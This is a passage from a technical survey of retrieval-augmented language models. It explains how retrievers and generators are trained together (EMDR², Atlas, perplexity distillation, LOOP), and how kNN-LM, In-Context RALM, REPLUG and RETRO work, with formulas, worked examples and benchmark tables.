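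EMDR² started from a retriever and reader pre-trained without marked passages. Training used 50 passages per question and refreshed the index every 500 steps on a machine with 16 A100 GPUs. EMDR² scored 52.5 on Natural Questions, while an ordinary FiD reader trained from the same starting weights, with the retriever kept fixed, scored 40.1. Most of that 12-point gap reflects how much the starting retriever could still improve. When the baseline's retriever also trained on questions with marked passages, FiD scored 50.4, about two points below EMDR², which used no marked passages.

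The retriever's starting point also stopped mattering after training with EMDR². The unsupervised retriever initially found an answer in its top 50 passages for 66.4% of the development questions, and a DPR retriever did so for 82.3%, but both reached 86.3% after training. So marked passages seem to be unnecessary when there are tens of thousands of questions and answers to train on and the retriever has had some useful pre-training.

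### Different targets from the same passages

Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Atlas*, compared attention distillation and EMDR² with two objectives of their own. Perplexity distillation also runs the reader on each passage alone, but its target ignores the retriever's current opinion of the passage:

$$t(z_k)=\frac{p(y\mid x,z_k)}{\sum_i p(y\mid x,z_i)}.$$

The retriever then minimises the KL divergence from this target, as in attention distillation.

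Suppose the retriever finds three passages for the question "Where was Ada Lovelace born?", with probabilities invented for this example. The EMDR² target for each passage $z$ is its probability given the question $x$ and the correct answer $y$, $p(z\mid x,y)$.

| Passage | Retriever's $p(z\mid x)$ | Reader's $p(y\mid x,z)$ | EMDR² target | Perplexity distillation target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovelace's work on computing | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
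| Lovelace's death in London | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Lovelace's birth in London | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.55 |

Both methods lower the score of the first passage and raise that of the third. Each score's update is proportional to the target minus the retriever's current probability. For the third passage, this difference is 0.13 under EMDR² and 0.45 under perplexity distillation, so perplexity distillation corrects a badly ranked passage much faster. Perplexity distillation stops updating the retriever once its probabilities are 0.18, 0.27 and 0.55. EMDR² instead recomputes its target as the retriever changes, and its objective is highest when all the probability is on the birth passage.

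Neither target works well for a question that needs two passages together, because neither passage makes the answer likely by itself. Leave-one-out perplexity distillation (LOOP) avoids this by removing one passage at a time and measuring how much worse the prediction gets. Its target is

$$t(z_k)=\frac{1/p(y\mid x,Z\setminus z_k)}{\sum_i 1/p(y\mid x,Z\setminus z_i)},$$

where $Z\setminus z_k$ is the set without passage $z_k$. If an answer depends on two passages, removing either one lowers its probability, so both get credit. But LOOP has the opposite weakness: if two passages contain the same fact, removing one makes little difference, and both look dispensable.

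LOOP's target can also be very flat. Suppose the reader has 20 passages, and removing one halves the probability of the answer while removing any other changes nothing. The important passage gets a target of $2/21$, or 9.5%, and each of the others gets 4.8%. Dividing the logarithms by a temperature below 1 before the softmax sharpens the target, and Izacard and colleagues treat this temperature as a setting to tune. LOOP also takes more computation than the other three methods, because the decoder has to run again on the remaining passages each time one is left out.

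No one objective has proved best in experiments. Sachan and colleagues had already tried the perplexity distillation target in place of EMDR². It scored slightly lower than EMDR² on the development questions of Natural Questions (49.9 versus 50.4) and TriviaQA (69.6 versus 71.1). On the much smaller WebQuestions, training diverged and the score fell to 28.8, compared with 49.9 for EMDR². But Izacard and colleagues found perplexity distillation more stable than EMDR² in their system, so stability probably depends on details such as the temperature and the starting weights.

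### How Atlas is built

Atlas trains a FiD reader and a retriever together, first on unlabelled text and then on the task. It was designed to learn knowledge-intensive tasks from a few dozen examples, which had previously required very large language models.

The retriever starts as Contriever, a dual encoder the size of BERT-base that represents a text by the average of its token vectors. Contriever learns without labeled passages, by treating two random stretches of the same document as a matching pair and stretches of other documents as negatives. MoCo, a technique that keeps vectors from earlier batches in a queue, provides far more negatives than fit in one batch.

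The reader starts as a version of T5 trained only on unlabelled text, with 770 million, 3 billion or 11 billion parameters. The store holds 37 million passages from Wikipedia and 350 million from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. For each training example, the system masks 15% of a piece of text from the same sources, in spans of about three tokens. It then retrieves 20 passages with the masked text as the query and trains the reader to fill in the gaps. It excludes the original passage from the search, as REALM did. The retriever trains at the same time by perplexity distillation.

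Izacard and colleagues also tried two other pre-training tasks, continuing a text from its first half and writing a Wikipedia section from its title. Both gave results similar to masking, which did slightly better. The full pre-training took 10,000 steps with 128 examples each, a small addition to the compute used to train T5.

### What does a fresh index cost?

Because Atlas trains its passage encoder, the stored vectors go out of date. The cost of recomputing them depends on the sizes of the store and the two networks. Suppose a forward pass over one passage takes computation proportional to the number of parameters. A training step with $B$ examples and $K$ passages per example then costs about $4BKP_L$, where $P_L$ is the size of the reader. The factor of 4 covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the recomputation of intermediate results that were discarded to save memory. Encoding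 $N$ passages with a retriever of size $P_R$ costs $NP_R$. If the system refreshes the index every $R$ steps, the overhead relative to training is

$$\frac{N P_R}{4BKP_L R}.$$

The retriever is about 25 times smaller than the 3-billion-parameter reader, so the overhead is $N/(100BKR)$. For the 37 million Wikipedia passages, 64 examples per step, 20 passages per example and a refresh every 1,000 steps, this gives

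$$\frac{37{,}000{,}000}{100\times64\times20\times1{,}000}\approx0.29,$$

or about 30% more computation. With the full store of 387 million passages and the same settings, the overhead would be about 300%. The final Atlas models use larger batches and refresh only every 2,500 steps, which by the same formula comes to about 60% for the 3-billion-parameter reader and 15% for the 11-billion one.

Re-encoding adds relatively more computation when fine-tuning on a few examples, because the training itself is so short. For its 64-example results on question answering, Atlas trains for 30 steps, each with 32 examples and 40 passages per example. By the formula above, re-encoding the Wikipedia passages once would take more than twice as much computation as all this training, even with the largest reader.

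Re-ranking takes less compute than repeatedly refreshing the index. The system uses the old index to retrieve more passages than it needs, re-encodes them with the current encoder, and gives the reader the best $K$. Retrieving ten times as many passages as the reader uses adds about 10% to the compute needed for training. However, a passage the old index ranks too low never reaches the re-ranking step, so the index may still need an occasional refresh.

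Query-side fine-tuning removes the overhead by freezing the passage encoder and training only the query encoder, as RAG does. The table compares these options for fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter Atlas. Scores are averages over Natural Questions, FEVER (fact-checking) and Wizard of Wikipedia (dialogue).

| Retriever during fine-tuning | 64 examples | 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both encoders trained, index refreshed | 44.1 | 51.7 |
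| Both encoders trained, top 100 re-ranked | 44.7 | 51.6 |
| Query encoder trained | 45.7 | 51.0 |
| Frozen | 41.1 | 48.3 |

With 64 examples, the most accurate way to train the retriever was to train only the query encoder, which also took the least computation. This may be because training fewer weights leaves less room for overfitting. With 1,024 examples, training both encoders was slightly better. Freezing the whole retriever lowered accuracy by several points in both cases, mostly on Natural Questions.

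Atlas also needs a lot of GPU memory to search its index. The full index takes 587 GB at 16 bits per number. Izacard and colleagues compressed it to 50 GB with little loss of accuracy, and compressed the Wikipedia index from 49 GB to 4 GB.

### What does joint pre-training teach?

The next table compares different kinds of pre-training instead, with the same three tasks and reader size. In every version with a retriever, the query encoder is trained during fine-tuning, so "fixed retriever" means the retriever was frozen only during pre-training.

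| Pre-training | 64 examples | 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book T5 | 26.5 | 34.2 |
| Retrieval, but no joint pre-training | 30.0 | 34.9 |
| Fixed retriever | 42.2 | 51.1 |
| Attention distillation | 43.0 | 51.4 |
| EMDR² | 43.3 | 49.6 |
| Perplexity distillation | 45.7 | 51.0 |
| LOOP | 43.7 | 50.8 |

Adding a retriever to T5 without joint pre-training hardly helps. With 64 examples, pre-training the reader on retrieved passages while the retriever stays fixed adds 12.2 points, and also training the retriever with perplexity distillation adds another 3.5. With 1,024 examples, training the retriever no longer helps, and the scores are 51.1 with a fixed retriever and 51.0 with a trained one.

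Izacard and colleagues infer that pre-training mainly affects the reader, which learns to use and combine information from passages. More training on text can't be the explanation, because the closed-book T5 had the same pre-training data and still did worst. Another experiment supports the inference. The 64-example score on Natural Questions fell from 42.7 to 32.9 when the pre-training examples still came from Wikipedia but the passages came from Common Crawl, probably because the passages were less relevant and the reader learned to rely on them less.

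But the inference applies mainly to learning from few examples. The version without joint pre-training had only 50 fine-tuning steps in the 64-example test, and 200 in the larger one, to learn to answer from 20 passages at once. The original FiD learned this in fine-tuning alone, but with tens of thousands of questions. The effect also varied widely across tasks, which the average doesn't show. With 64 examples, joint pre-training with a fixed retriever raised Natural Questions from 9.0 to 39.9 and FEVER from 67.0 to 72.4, while the dialogue task barely changed.

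Training the retriever can still be important. Contriever was already competent when pre-training began, and the earlier table shows that freezing it during fine-tuning lowers the score by 2.7 points even with 1,024 examples. The retriever seems to learn about as much from a few hundred examples of the task as from pre-training.

### Atlas with 64 examples

Atlas, with 11 billion parameters, scored 42.4 on Natural Questions using 64 training examples. PaLM, Google's 2022 language model with 540 billion parameters, scored 39.6. Atlas scored 45.1 when its store contained only Wikipedia as of December 2018, close to when people asked the questions.

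Izacard and colleagues fine-tuned Atlas on the 64 examples, changing the weights of both the reader and the query encoder. PaLM was given its examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights, and it had no text store. The comparison shows that a small system with retrieval and fine-tuning can match a much larger one without either, but it doesn't separate the two effects. The closed-book T5 in the ablations is a better control for retrieval because it had the same fine-tuning, and the difference there was 19 points.

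Comparing Atlas with Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model, removes a different part of the ambiguity, because both systems had retrieved text. Gopher scored 38.4 with 15 examples in its prompt and 50 passages from Google Search, using a method that ran the model 450 times per question. Atlas scored 38.7 with 50 passages after fine-tuning on the same 15 examples.

On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, retrieval made up for less of the difference in model size. With five examples per subject, the 11-billion-parameter Atlas scored 43.4 and the closed-book T5 scored 36.1. Averaging over different orders of the answer options, which corrects for a bias towards particular letters, raised Atlas's score to 47.9. Chinchilla, a closed-book model with 70 billion parameters, scored 67.5. Exam questions often require reasoning as well as facts, and sometimes no available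 passage states the answer outright. Izacard and colleagues inspected 50 questions that a version of Atlas had answered correctly, and only 26% came with a passage that contained all the necessary information in a straightforward form.

Atlas scored 60.4 on Natural Questions with the full training set, or 64.0 when it retrieved from the 2018 Wikipedia. Increasing the reader from 3 to 11 billion parameters added only 0.6 points with the full training set, compared with 3.7 points with 64 examples.

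### Joint training in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has applied these ideas to larger, decoder-only generators. In *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025) examined whether training the retriever and generator together is worth the extra effort. They paired two small embedding models with two generators of 7 and 8 billion parameters and averaged the results. They tested on HotpotQA and on PopQA, a set of questions about entities, many of them obscure.

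| What is fine-tuned | HotpotQA, EM | PopQA, EM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.3 | 12.6 |
| Retriever, with marked passages | 11.1 | 18.2 |
| Generator | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Both, separately | 29.3 | 40.6 |
| Both, jointly with the RAG-Token objective | 29.5 | 41.6 |

Joint training was hardly better than separate training and took much longer, 49 hours compared with 27 on HotpotQA. Its main benefit is that it doesn't need passages marked as relevant. With either method, training the retriever is worthwhile on PopQA, where it adds over eight points, but on HotpotQA nearly all of the gain comes from training the generator. The jointly trained retriever found relevant passages slightly more often than the one trained on marked passages, but Lawton and colleagues note that the latter was trained with batches of only eight and might improve with larger ones.

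Cao and colleagues developed JSA-RAG because they took the near-tie between Atlas's objectives as a sign that the field needs a more principled one. They also combined separate and joint reading. After training the retriever with one passage at a time, they froze it and trained the generator further on ten passages joined in a single input. This raised JSA-RAG's score from 51.1 to 52.4 on Natural Questions and from 75.2 to 76.1 on TriviaQA.

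Another approach backpropagates the generator's loss through the choice of passages. *CLaRa* (He, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compresses each document into a short series of vectors, which it uses both to rank documents and as the generator's input in place of text. The compressor stays frozen, so the index does not need refreshing, and a single next-token loss trains the query encoder and the generator.

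Choosing the top $k$ documents normally blocks the gradient, because a tiny change in a score usually leaves the choice unchanged. CLaRa uses a straight-through estimator,

$$S=S_{\text{hard}}+\big(S_{\text{soft}}-\text{SG}(S_{\text{soft}})\big),$$

where $S_{\text{hard}}$ is 1 for the chosen document and 0 for the rest, and $S_{\text{soft}}$ is a softmax over the scores. The two soft terms cancel when the model computes its output, so the generator gets exactly the chosen document. In the backward pass, only the middle term has a gradient, and training proceeds as if the choice had been a weighted mixture.

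With text compressed to one sixteenth of its original length, CLaRa averaged 31.7 EM on four question-answering datasets, below the published average of 36.6 for DRO, a jointly trained system that uses ordinary text. He et al. describe CLaRa as outperforming text-based systems, but that holds only for some datasets and scores. CLaRa also only re-ranks 20 documents that another retriever has found, so it doesn't learn to search the whole store. But it re-ranks them well. On HotpotQA, when the 20 documents were sure to include the relevant ones, CLaRa placed 96.2% of the relevant documents in its top five, compared with 85.9% for a supervised re-ranker.

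Search agents, language models that search several times while working on a question, make the labelling problem harder because they write their own intermediate queries, which have no reference answers. *Agentic-R* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each of 20 candidate passages to the agent, lets it continue to a final answer, and checks whether that answer is correct. Often several passages lead to a correct answer, perhaps because a later search would have succeeded anyway. A larger language model breaks these ties by rating how well each passage answers the intermediate query, from 0 to 100. The top passage becomes a positive example only if it led to a correct answer and its rating is at least 60.

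Training then alternates between the agent and the retriever, much as in attention distillation. The agent trains by reinforcement learning while the retriever stays fixed, and the agent's improved queries then provide new training data for the retriever. Liu and colleagues report higher accuracy on seven datasets and fewer searches per question than with off-the-shelf retrievers. They note that most search agents still use a retriever that was never trained on feedback from the model that uses it.

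## What can retrieval add to a language model that is not retrained?

All the systems described so far train the reader. Training it is often impractical because the model is too large or because its owner offers it only through an API, which accepts text and returns text or probabilities. A text store can still help a frozen model. kNN-LM uses the store to adjust the model's output probabilities, and prompt-based retrieval adds passages from it to the model's input.

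### Neighbours that vote on the next token

Khandelwal and colleagues built kNN-LM on the idea that recognising similar contexts is easier than predicting what follows them. For example, anyone who knows English can tell that "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" have much the same continuations, even if they can't name any of his books.

To build the store, the frozen model processes a collection of text once. For every token $v_i$, it saves a vector $k_i=f(c_i)$ that represents the preceding context $c_i$. To predict the token after a new context $x$, the system finds the set $\mathcal{N}$ of stored vectors nearest to $f(x)$ and turns their distances into probabilities:

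$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{i\in\mathcal{N},\,v_i=y}e^{-d(k_i,f(x))}}{\sum_{i\in\mathcal{N}}e^{-d(k_i,f(x))}},$$

where $d$ is the squared Euclidean distance. It then mixes them with the model's own probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x)=\lambda\,p_{\text{kNN}}(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(y\mid x).$$

In one of Khandelwal and colleagues' test sentences, a singer makes her operatic debut as Micaela "in Bizet's", and the next word is "Carmen". The table shows three of the neighbours they found, but the distances in it are invented.

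| Stored context | Next token | $d$ | $e^{-d}$ | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahler's new operas, "including Bizet's" | Carmen | 1 | 0.368 | 0.665 |
| A piano piece on themes from "Georges Bizet's" | opera | 2 | 0.135 | 0.245 |
| London premieres of "such operas as Bizet's" | Carmen | 3 | 0.050 | 0.090 |

"Carmen" gets a probability of $0.665+0.090=0.755$ from the neighbours and 0.167 from the model alone. With $\lambda=0.25$, the mixture gives it $0.25\times0.755+0.75\times0.167=0.314$. A token that gets zero probability from the neighbours loses a quarter of the probability it had from the model alone.

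The real system uses 1,024 neighbours. On WikiText-103, a standard collection of 103 million tokens from Wikipedia, it lowered the test perplexity of a 247-million-parameter model from 18.65 to 16.12. The best published figure is 15.79, a reduction of 2.9, but it was achieved with a second store that holds the earlier part of the test document.

Replacing the store adapts the model to a new kind of text. A model trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.84 on books, which fell to 20.47 with a store made from other books. A model trained on books scored 11.89, so the store closed about 60% of the gap between the two models. The best $\lambda$ here was 0.65, because the neighbours were more useful than the model's own predictions. A store can also be much larger than the training set. A model trained on 100 million Wikipedia tokens with a store of 3 billion had a perplexity of 13.73, while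 the same architecture trained on all 3 billion had 15.17.

### Why does it help to look up the training data?

In the main WikiText-103 experiment, the store held only text the model had already trained on. Khandelwal and colleagues suggested that a store can memorise this text without making the model worse at representing which contexts are similar. They trained another network until it predicted every training token perfectly, but mixing its predictions with the original model's lowered perplexity by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 for kNN-LM.

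Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, looked for the cause by comparing kNN-LM with an ordinary output layer. An output layer holds one vector per vocabulary token and applies a softmax to the dot products of these vectors with the context vector. kNN-LM does something similar with about 5,000 stored vectors per vocabulary token. It also takes its context vector from an earlier point, after the last layer's self-attention but before the feed-forward network that processes each token separately. Xu and colleagues changed these features one at a time:

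| Version | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Base model | 21.75 |
| kNN-LM | 19.17 |
| kNN-LM with the context vector used by the output layer | 20.73 |
| No store, but a second output layer on the earlier vector | 20.35 |
| kNN-LM with exact search and exact distances | 19.74 |

The second output layer recovers a little over half of the gain without retrieval, so much of kNN-LM's benefit comes from using two representations of the context. The rest seems to require stored examples, since perplexity kept falling as the store grew, while giving the second output layer more vectors per token brought no consistent improvement.

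Exact search gave kNN-LM worse results than the usual approximate search. Xu and colleagues suspect that the approximation errors prevent overfitting to the training text. If so, the advantage may disappear when the store holds text the model has never seen. The temperature of the softmax over distances also affects the results, and the default happened to be nearly ideal in the original experiments. Xu and colleagues tested and rejected several other explanations for kNN-LM's gains, including that it helps only because averaging any two models helps.

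### Which predictions improve?

Khandelwal and colleagues found that kNN-LM's improvements were clearest for rare patterns such as names and facts. In *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds for rare tokens in general. WikiText-103's test set shares much of its vocabulary with the training set, so they made a new split with many rare tokens in the test articles. With GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), kNN-LM lowered perplexity from 14.37 to 10.74 on the original split but only from 17.30 to 15.68 on the new one.

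When the correct token occurred fewer than about 100,000 times in the store, the neighbours gave it a lower probability on average than GPT-2 did. When the correct token was rare, it was usually missing from the neighbours. The stored vectors for a rare token are spread out and mixed with those of other tokens, and compression distorts them more than those of common tokens.

This is strong evidence against the idea that kNN-LM mainly helps with rare tokens, but it doesn't prove that their perplexity gets worse. With $\lambda=0.25$, the mixture is never below three quarters of the model's own probability, so a token's log-probability can fall by at most $\ln(4/3)=0.29$. It can rise by much more. In one of Khandelwal and colleagues' examples, the model gave the right word a probability of 0.025 and the neighbours gave it 0.995. The mixture is 0.268, a gain of 2.37 in log-probability, which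 offsets eight of the worst possible losses. A few such gains can therefore improve perplexity even if many other tokens become slightly less probable.

kNN-LM can help a model handle sentences that contain rare words, even if it can't reliably retrieve those words. Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, gave models pairs of sentences, one of them ungrammatical, and counted how often the model assigned the grammatical one a higher probability. On relative clauses with rare words, a kNN store raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 41% to 70%. With common words, accuracy rose from 89% to 95%. Neighbours with the same grammatical structure helped most, and stores that represented only word meanings were mostly useless.

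### Lower perplexity, but no better text

Lower perplexity is a much weaker sign of a better model for kNN-LM than it usually is. In *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-2 small the first 100 tokens of 5,000 WikiText-103 passages and had it write the next 150, with and without a store. The store lowered the model's perplexity on human text from 14.8 to 12.6, but MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text overall, barely changed, from 0.773 to 0.793. The generated text also became less predictable to GPT-3, and its names matched those in the real continuation no better than before. Three English teachers and editors each compared 45 pairs of continuations and preferred the model without the store 51% of the time. That sample is too small to rule out a modest difference, but it shows no improvement comparable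 to the one in perplexity.

kNN-LM raised the probability of the correct token in only 42% of cases. Averaged over a test set, the large gains dominate. When the model is writing, however, each token it chooses affects everything after it, and slightly worse predictions most of the time can cancel out the occasional large gain. The neighbours' probabilities also became less certain, relative to the model's own, as the generated text got longer. The likely reason is that the model's own writing drifts away from the human-written contexts in the store.

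In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) found a similar mismatch on 22 datasets with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They built one store of 610 million tokens from Wikipedia, news and reviews, and another of 200 million tokens from mathematics textbooks. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B with the first store.

| Test | Without store | With store |
|---|---|---|
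| WikiText-103, perplexity (lower is better) | 10.63 | 9.74 |
| Sentiment of customer reviews | 74.6 | 77.0 |
| Natural Questions | 23.2 | 22.5 |
| HotpotQA | 22.7 | 22.5 |
| Hard science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 41.8 | 38.3 |
| Mathematics word problems (GSM8K) | 14.8 | 12.1 |

The store helped with some tasks that depend on matching familiar patterns but generally made reasoning slightly worse. The mathematics store didn't help Llama-2 with word problems either.

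Poor retrieval explains only part of this. Geng and colleagues also built stores that included the test questions and their answers, so the right answer was always among the neighbours. Llama-3-8B's score rose from 23.6 to 46.4 on Natural Questions and from 25.1 to 49.9 on HotpotQA, but the model still got about half of the questions wrong.

One failure with the ordinary store shows why. Llama-2 on its own correctly answered "Tesco" when asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK. kNN-LM answered "Asda" because the store contained a news article in which the words "Supermarket giant" came just before "Asda", and that context was very similar to the question. kNN-LM raises the probability of a token that followed a similar context, without checking whether the stored sentence answers the question.

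### Storing a vector for every token

The other obstacle is size. Borgeaud and colleagues calculate that the vectors for 4 billion Wikipedia tokens take 15 TB, while RETRO's chunk index for the same text takes 215 GB. Khandelwal and colleagues compressed each vector to 64 bytes for searching, which would bring 4 billion tokens down to about 256 GB. But on WikiText-103, computing the final distances from the compressed vectors instead of the originals raised perplexity from 16.06 to 16.5. The vectors are also specific to one model, so switching models means encoding the whole store again.

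Two projects replace the store with a network. *Memory Decoder* (2025) trains a model of 124 million parameters to imitate the probabilities that the neighbours would give. Mixing in its predictions lowered GPT-2 Large's perplexity from 15.80 to about 12. *MLP Memory* (2025) trains a network on the same kind of target, with the language model's internal vectors as input. Both avoid the search, but they put the knowledge back in weights, where it is hard to edit or trace to a source. *kNNProxy* (2026) applies the original method outside text generation, using a small store to make one model's probabilities resemble another's in order to detect machine-written text.

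### Adding a passage to the prompt

Supplying text at the input needs no access to the model's internal vectors. Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, simply placed a retrieved passage before the text and left the model unchanged. They called this In-Context RALM, where RALM stands for retrieval-augmented language model. If $s$ is the number of tokens between searches and $q_j$ is the query after $j$ such intervals, the probability of a text is

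$$p(x)=\prod_{j}\prod_{i=1}^{s}p_\theta\big(x_{sj+i}\mid[R(q_j);\,x_{<sj+i}]\big),$$

where $R(q_j)$ is the best passage for the query and the semicolon means joining the two texts.

More frequent searches gave better predictions, and Ram and colleagues settled on one every four tokens. Each new passage changes the model's vectors for all the text that follows it, so the model must reprocess the text so far. With an input of 1,024 tokens, it may reprocess nearly all of them to predict the next four. The query was the last 32 tokens, because shorter queries left out useful context and longer ones gave too little weight to the most recent words. BM25 worked better than three dense retrievers that had not been trained on labelled questions.

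Adding one Wikipedia passage retrieved with BM25 lowered GPT-2 XL's perplexity per word on WikiText-103 from 20.0 to 16.6. Across five kinds of text, retrieval helped GPT-2 about as much as making the model two or three times as large. The gains varied by model, with LLaMA-7B's perplexity falling from 9.9 to 8.8 but LLaMA-33B's only from 6.3 to 6.1.

Choosing a better passage helped further. The system can give a language model each of BM25's top 16 passages in turn and keep the one that best helps it predict the last 16 tokens already written. This lowered GPT-2 XL's perplexity to 16.1. A small reranker trained to predict which passage would help with the upcoming tokens lowered it to 15.4. The reranker was trained with the same objective as REALM and RAG, but with the language model frozen.

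The percentage reduction in average negative log-probability allows a rough comparison between In-Context RALM and kNN-LM, because it doesn't depend on whether a study counts words or tokens. For GPT-2 XL on the original WikiText-103 split, the reduction is 6% for In-Context RALM with BM25 and 11% for kNN-LM in Nishida and colleagues' experiment. But the two methods used different datastores, and kNN-LM's reduction fell to 3% on the split with more rare tokens.

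Putting retrieved passages in the prompt improved question answering. With two DPR passages and no examples of the task, LLaMA-13B's score rose from 12.0 to 31.0 EM on Natural Questions and from 54.8 to 60.1 on TriviaQA. LLaMA-7B with passages scored 28.0 on Natural Questions, twice as much as LLaMA-33B without them. kNN-LM, by contrast, had brought Llama-2-7B no gain on Natural Questions. The two studies used different scoring and different stores, but these differences are unlikely to explain so large a contrast.

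### REPLUG: one run for each passage

Models in early 2023 had short context windows (the maximum length of their input), so only a few passages fitted in a prompt. *REPLUG* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) avoided this limit by running the model separately for each passage and taking a weighted average of the next-token probabilities, as RAG-Token does, but with a generator not trained for it. The weights are a softmax over the cosine similarities between each passage's vector and the input's, which makes them almost equal. For example, similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 give weights of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30.

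REPLUG runs the model once for each passage, so with ten passages it processes the input ten times. If the input and each passage are 128 tokens long, it processes 2,560 tokens, compared with 1,408 for a single joined prompt. But as with Fusion-in-Decoder, processing the passages separately requires computing fewer attention scores, in this case a third as many.

REPLUG LSR (for LM-supervised retrieval) also trains the retriever, while the language model stays frozen. Shi and colleagues took 800,000 256-token texts and used the first half of each as a query. The retriever, initially Contriever, found 20 documents for each query. GPT-3 Curie, a 6.7-billion-parameter model available only through an API, then computed the probability of the second half with each document in the prompt. Training moved the retriever's probabilities towards these scores, much as in Atlas's perplexity distillation,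 except that the scoring model never changes. The system recomputed the index every 3,000 steps. The method requires an API that returns the probability of a given text, not just a generated answer.

The table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex, both listed with 175 billion parameters. Codex had five solved examples in its prompt for MMLU and 16 for the other two question sets.

| Test | Model alone | REPLUG | REPLUG LSR |
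|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, bits per byte on varied text (lower is better) | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Codex, MMLU | 68.3 | 71.4 | 71.8 |
| Codex, Natural Questions | 40.6 | 44.7 | 45.5 |
| Codex, TriviaQA | 73.6 | 76.8 | 77.3 |

Shi and colleagues report these gains as percentages of the original score, so their 12% improvement on Natural Questions is 4.9 points. Most of the gain on questions came from retrieval, and tuning the retriever added less than a point. Averaging over several runs does not explain the gain, because averaging with random documents made GPT-3 Curie's predictions worse. Averaging also seems to have little advantage over putting all the passages in one prompt. Codex scored 44.2 on Natural Questions with ten Contriever passages in one prompt, half a point below REPLUG. *RA-DIT* (2023) later adopted REPLUG's averaging to stay within the context window, but that reason is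 much weaker now that models accept far longer prompts.

### What can the frozen model do with the text?

Suppose one stored document says "The club's new captain is Novak", another gives Novak's birthplace as Split, and someone asks where the club's captain was born. kNN-LM can raise the probability of "Novak" after a context like the one in the first document, and of "Split" after a context like the one in the second. But the network never processes either document, so it can't use the first to find out whose birthplace it needs. Borgeaud and colleagues also argue that mixing in retrieval results at the output limits a model's ability to reason about retrieved text.

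When both sentences are in one prompt, the model's self-attention can connect them in every layer, using the reading skills it learned in pre-training. REPLUG is in between, but it has the same limit as RAG because each run includes only one of the two facts.

| Method | Access needed | Extra work | Can combine two passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN-LM | Internal vectors and output probabilities | A search for every token | No |
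| In-Context RALM | Text input | A search and a rerun of the text every few tokens, or once per question | Yes, if both are in the prompt |
| REPLUG | Text input and output probabilities | A run for each passage | No |

A passage in the prompt can also make the answer worse, as the random documents did, and a frozen model can't learn from such mistakes. Solved examples in the prompt can make up for some of the missing training by showing the model what kind of answer to give. They can't help if the search misses the necessary passage, so current agents that rewrite their queries and search again can do better than a model that searches only once.

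## How does RETRO retrieve while it generates?

RETRO, short for Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer, brings in retrieved text through extra cross-attention layers, so it can fetch new text every 64 tokens and keep its earlier computation. In-Context RALM, by contrast, has to reprocess the text so far each time it replaces the retrieved passage. Borgeaud and colleagues designed RETRO for a store of 1.75 trillion tokens, over 400 times the size of English Wikipedia.

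### Chunks and their continuations

RETRO splits an input of 2,048 tokens into 32 chunks of 64, and it splits the store the same way. For each stored chunk $N$, the index holds one vector, the average of the vectors that a frozen BERT produces for the chunk's tokens. A search with a chunk $C$ returns the $k$ stored chunks with the smallest distance

$$d(C,N)=\lVert\text{BERT}(C)-\text{BERT}(N)\rVert^2,$$

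which are called its neighbours. Each neighbour comes with its continuation $F$, the 64 tokens that followed it in its own document. Training uses two neighbours per chunk.

The continuation improves prediction more than the neighbour does. If a stored chunk resembles the text so far, the text that followed it may resemble what comes next. Borgeaud and colleagues tested this on C4, a large collection of web pages, with a model of 247 million parameters. Retrieving both neighbours and continuations lowered its score from 0.987 to 0.822 bits per byte. Neighbours alone gave 22% of that improvement, and continuations alone gave 56%.

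During training, RETRO, like REALM, avoids retrieving the text it has to predict. RETRO does this by skipping neighbours from the same document as that text.

BERT's vectors find related text even though they were never trained for search. In a test restricted to Wikipedia, neighbours tended to come from articles two or three links from the source article, while random pairs of articles are more than five links apart on average.

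### From neighbours to predictions

A small encoder with two layers and about 19 million parameters first turns each neighbour and its continuation, 128 tokens in all, into vectors. It processes the neighbours separately, as Fusion-in-Decoder does with passages. It also cross-attends to the main network's vectors for the chunk used to retrieve the neighbours, so it can encode the same neighbour differently for different chunks.

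The main network is a decoder-only transformer. In every third layer, starting from the sixth, RETRO adds a step called chunked cross-attention between the self-attention and the feed-forward network. (The table of settings for the two larger models starts at the ninth layer instead.) Let $m$ be the chunk length, $h_j$ the vector at position $j$, and $E_u$ the encoded neighbours of chunk $u$. Then for $i=1,\dots,m$,

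$$\text{CCA}(H,E)_{um+i-1}=\text{CA}(h_{um+i-1},E_u),$$

where CA is ordinary cross-attention. The first $m-1$ positions have no finished chunk behind them, so their vectors pass through unchanged.

Each position attends to only $2\times128=256$ encoded tokens, so the whole input needs about 524,000 attention scores per layer. Adding the neighbours of all 32 chunks to the input instead would make it 10,240 tokens long, and self-attention would need 105 million scores per layer.

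RETRO's cross-attention also encodes position. It treats each neighbour as aligned with the chunk that retrieved it, and the neighbour's continuation as aligned with the next chunk. This helps the model attend to roughly the right part of the continuation.

Most of these details have small effects. In the same C4 test, where lower scores are better, removing the position information raised the score from 0.822 to 0.826, and removing the encoder's link to the retrieving chunk raised it to 0.829. Tripling the encoder's depth lowered it only to 0.821. Using cross-attention in every layer raised it to 0.860.

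### Which tokens can use which neighbours?

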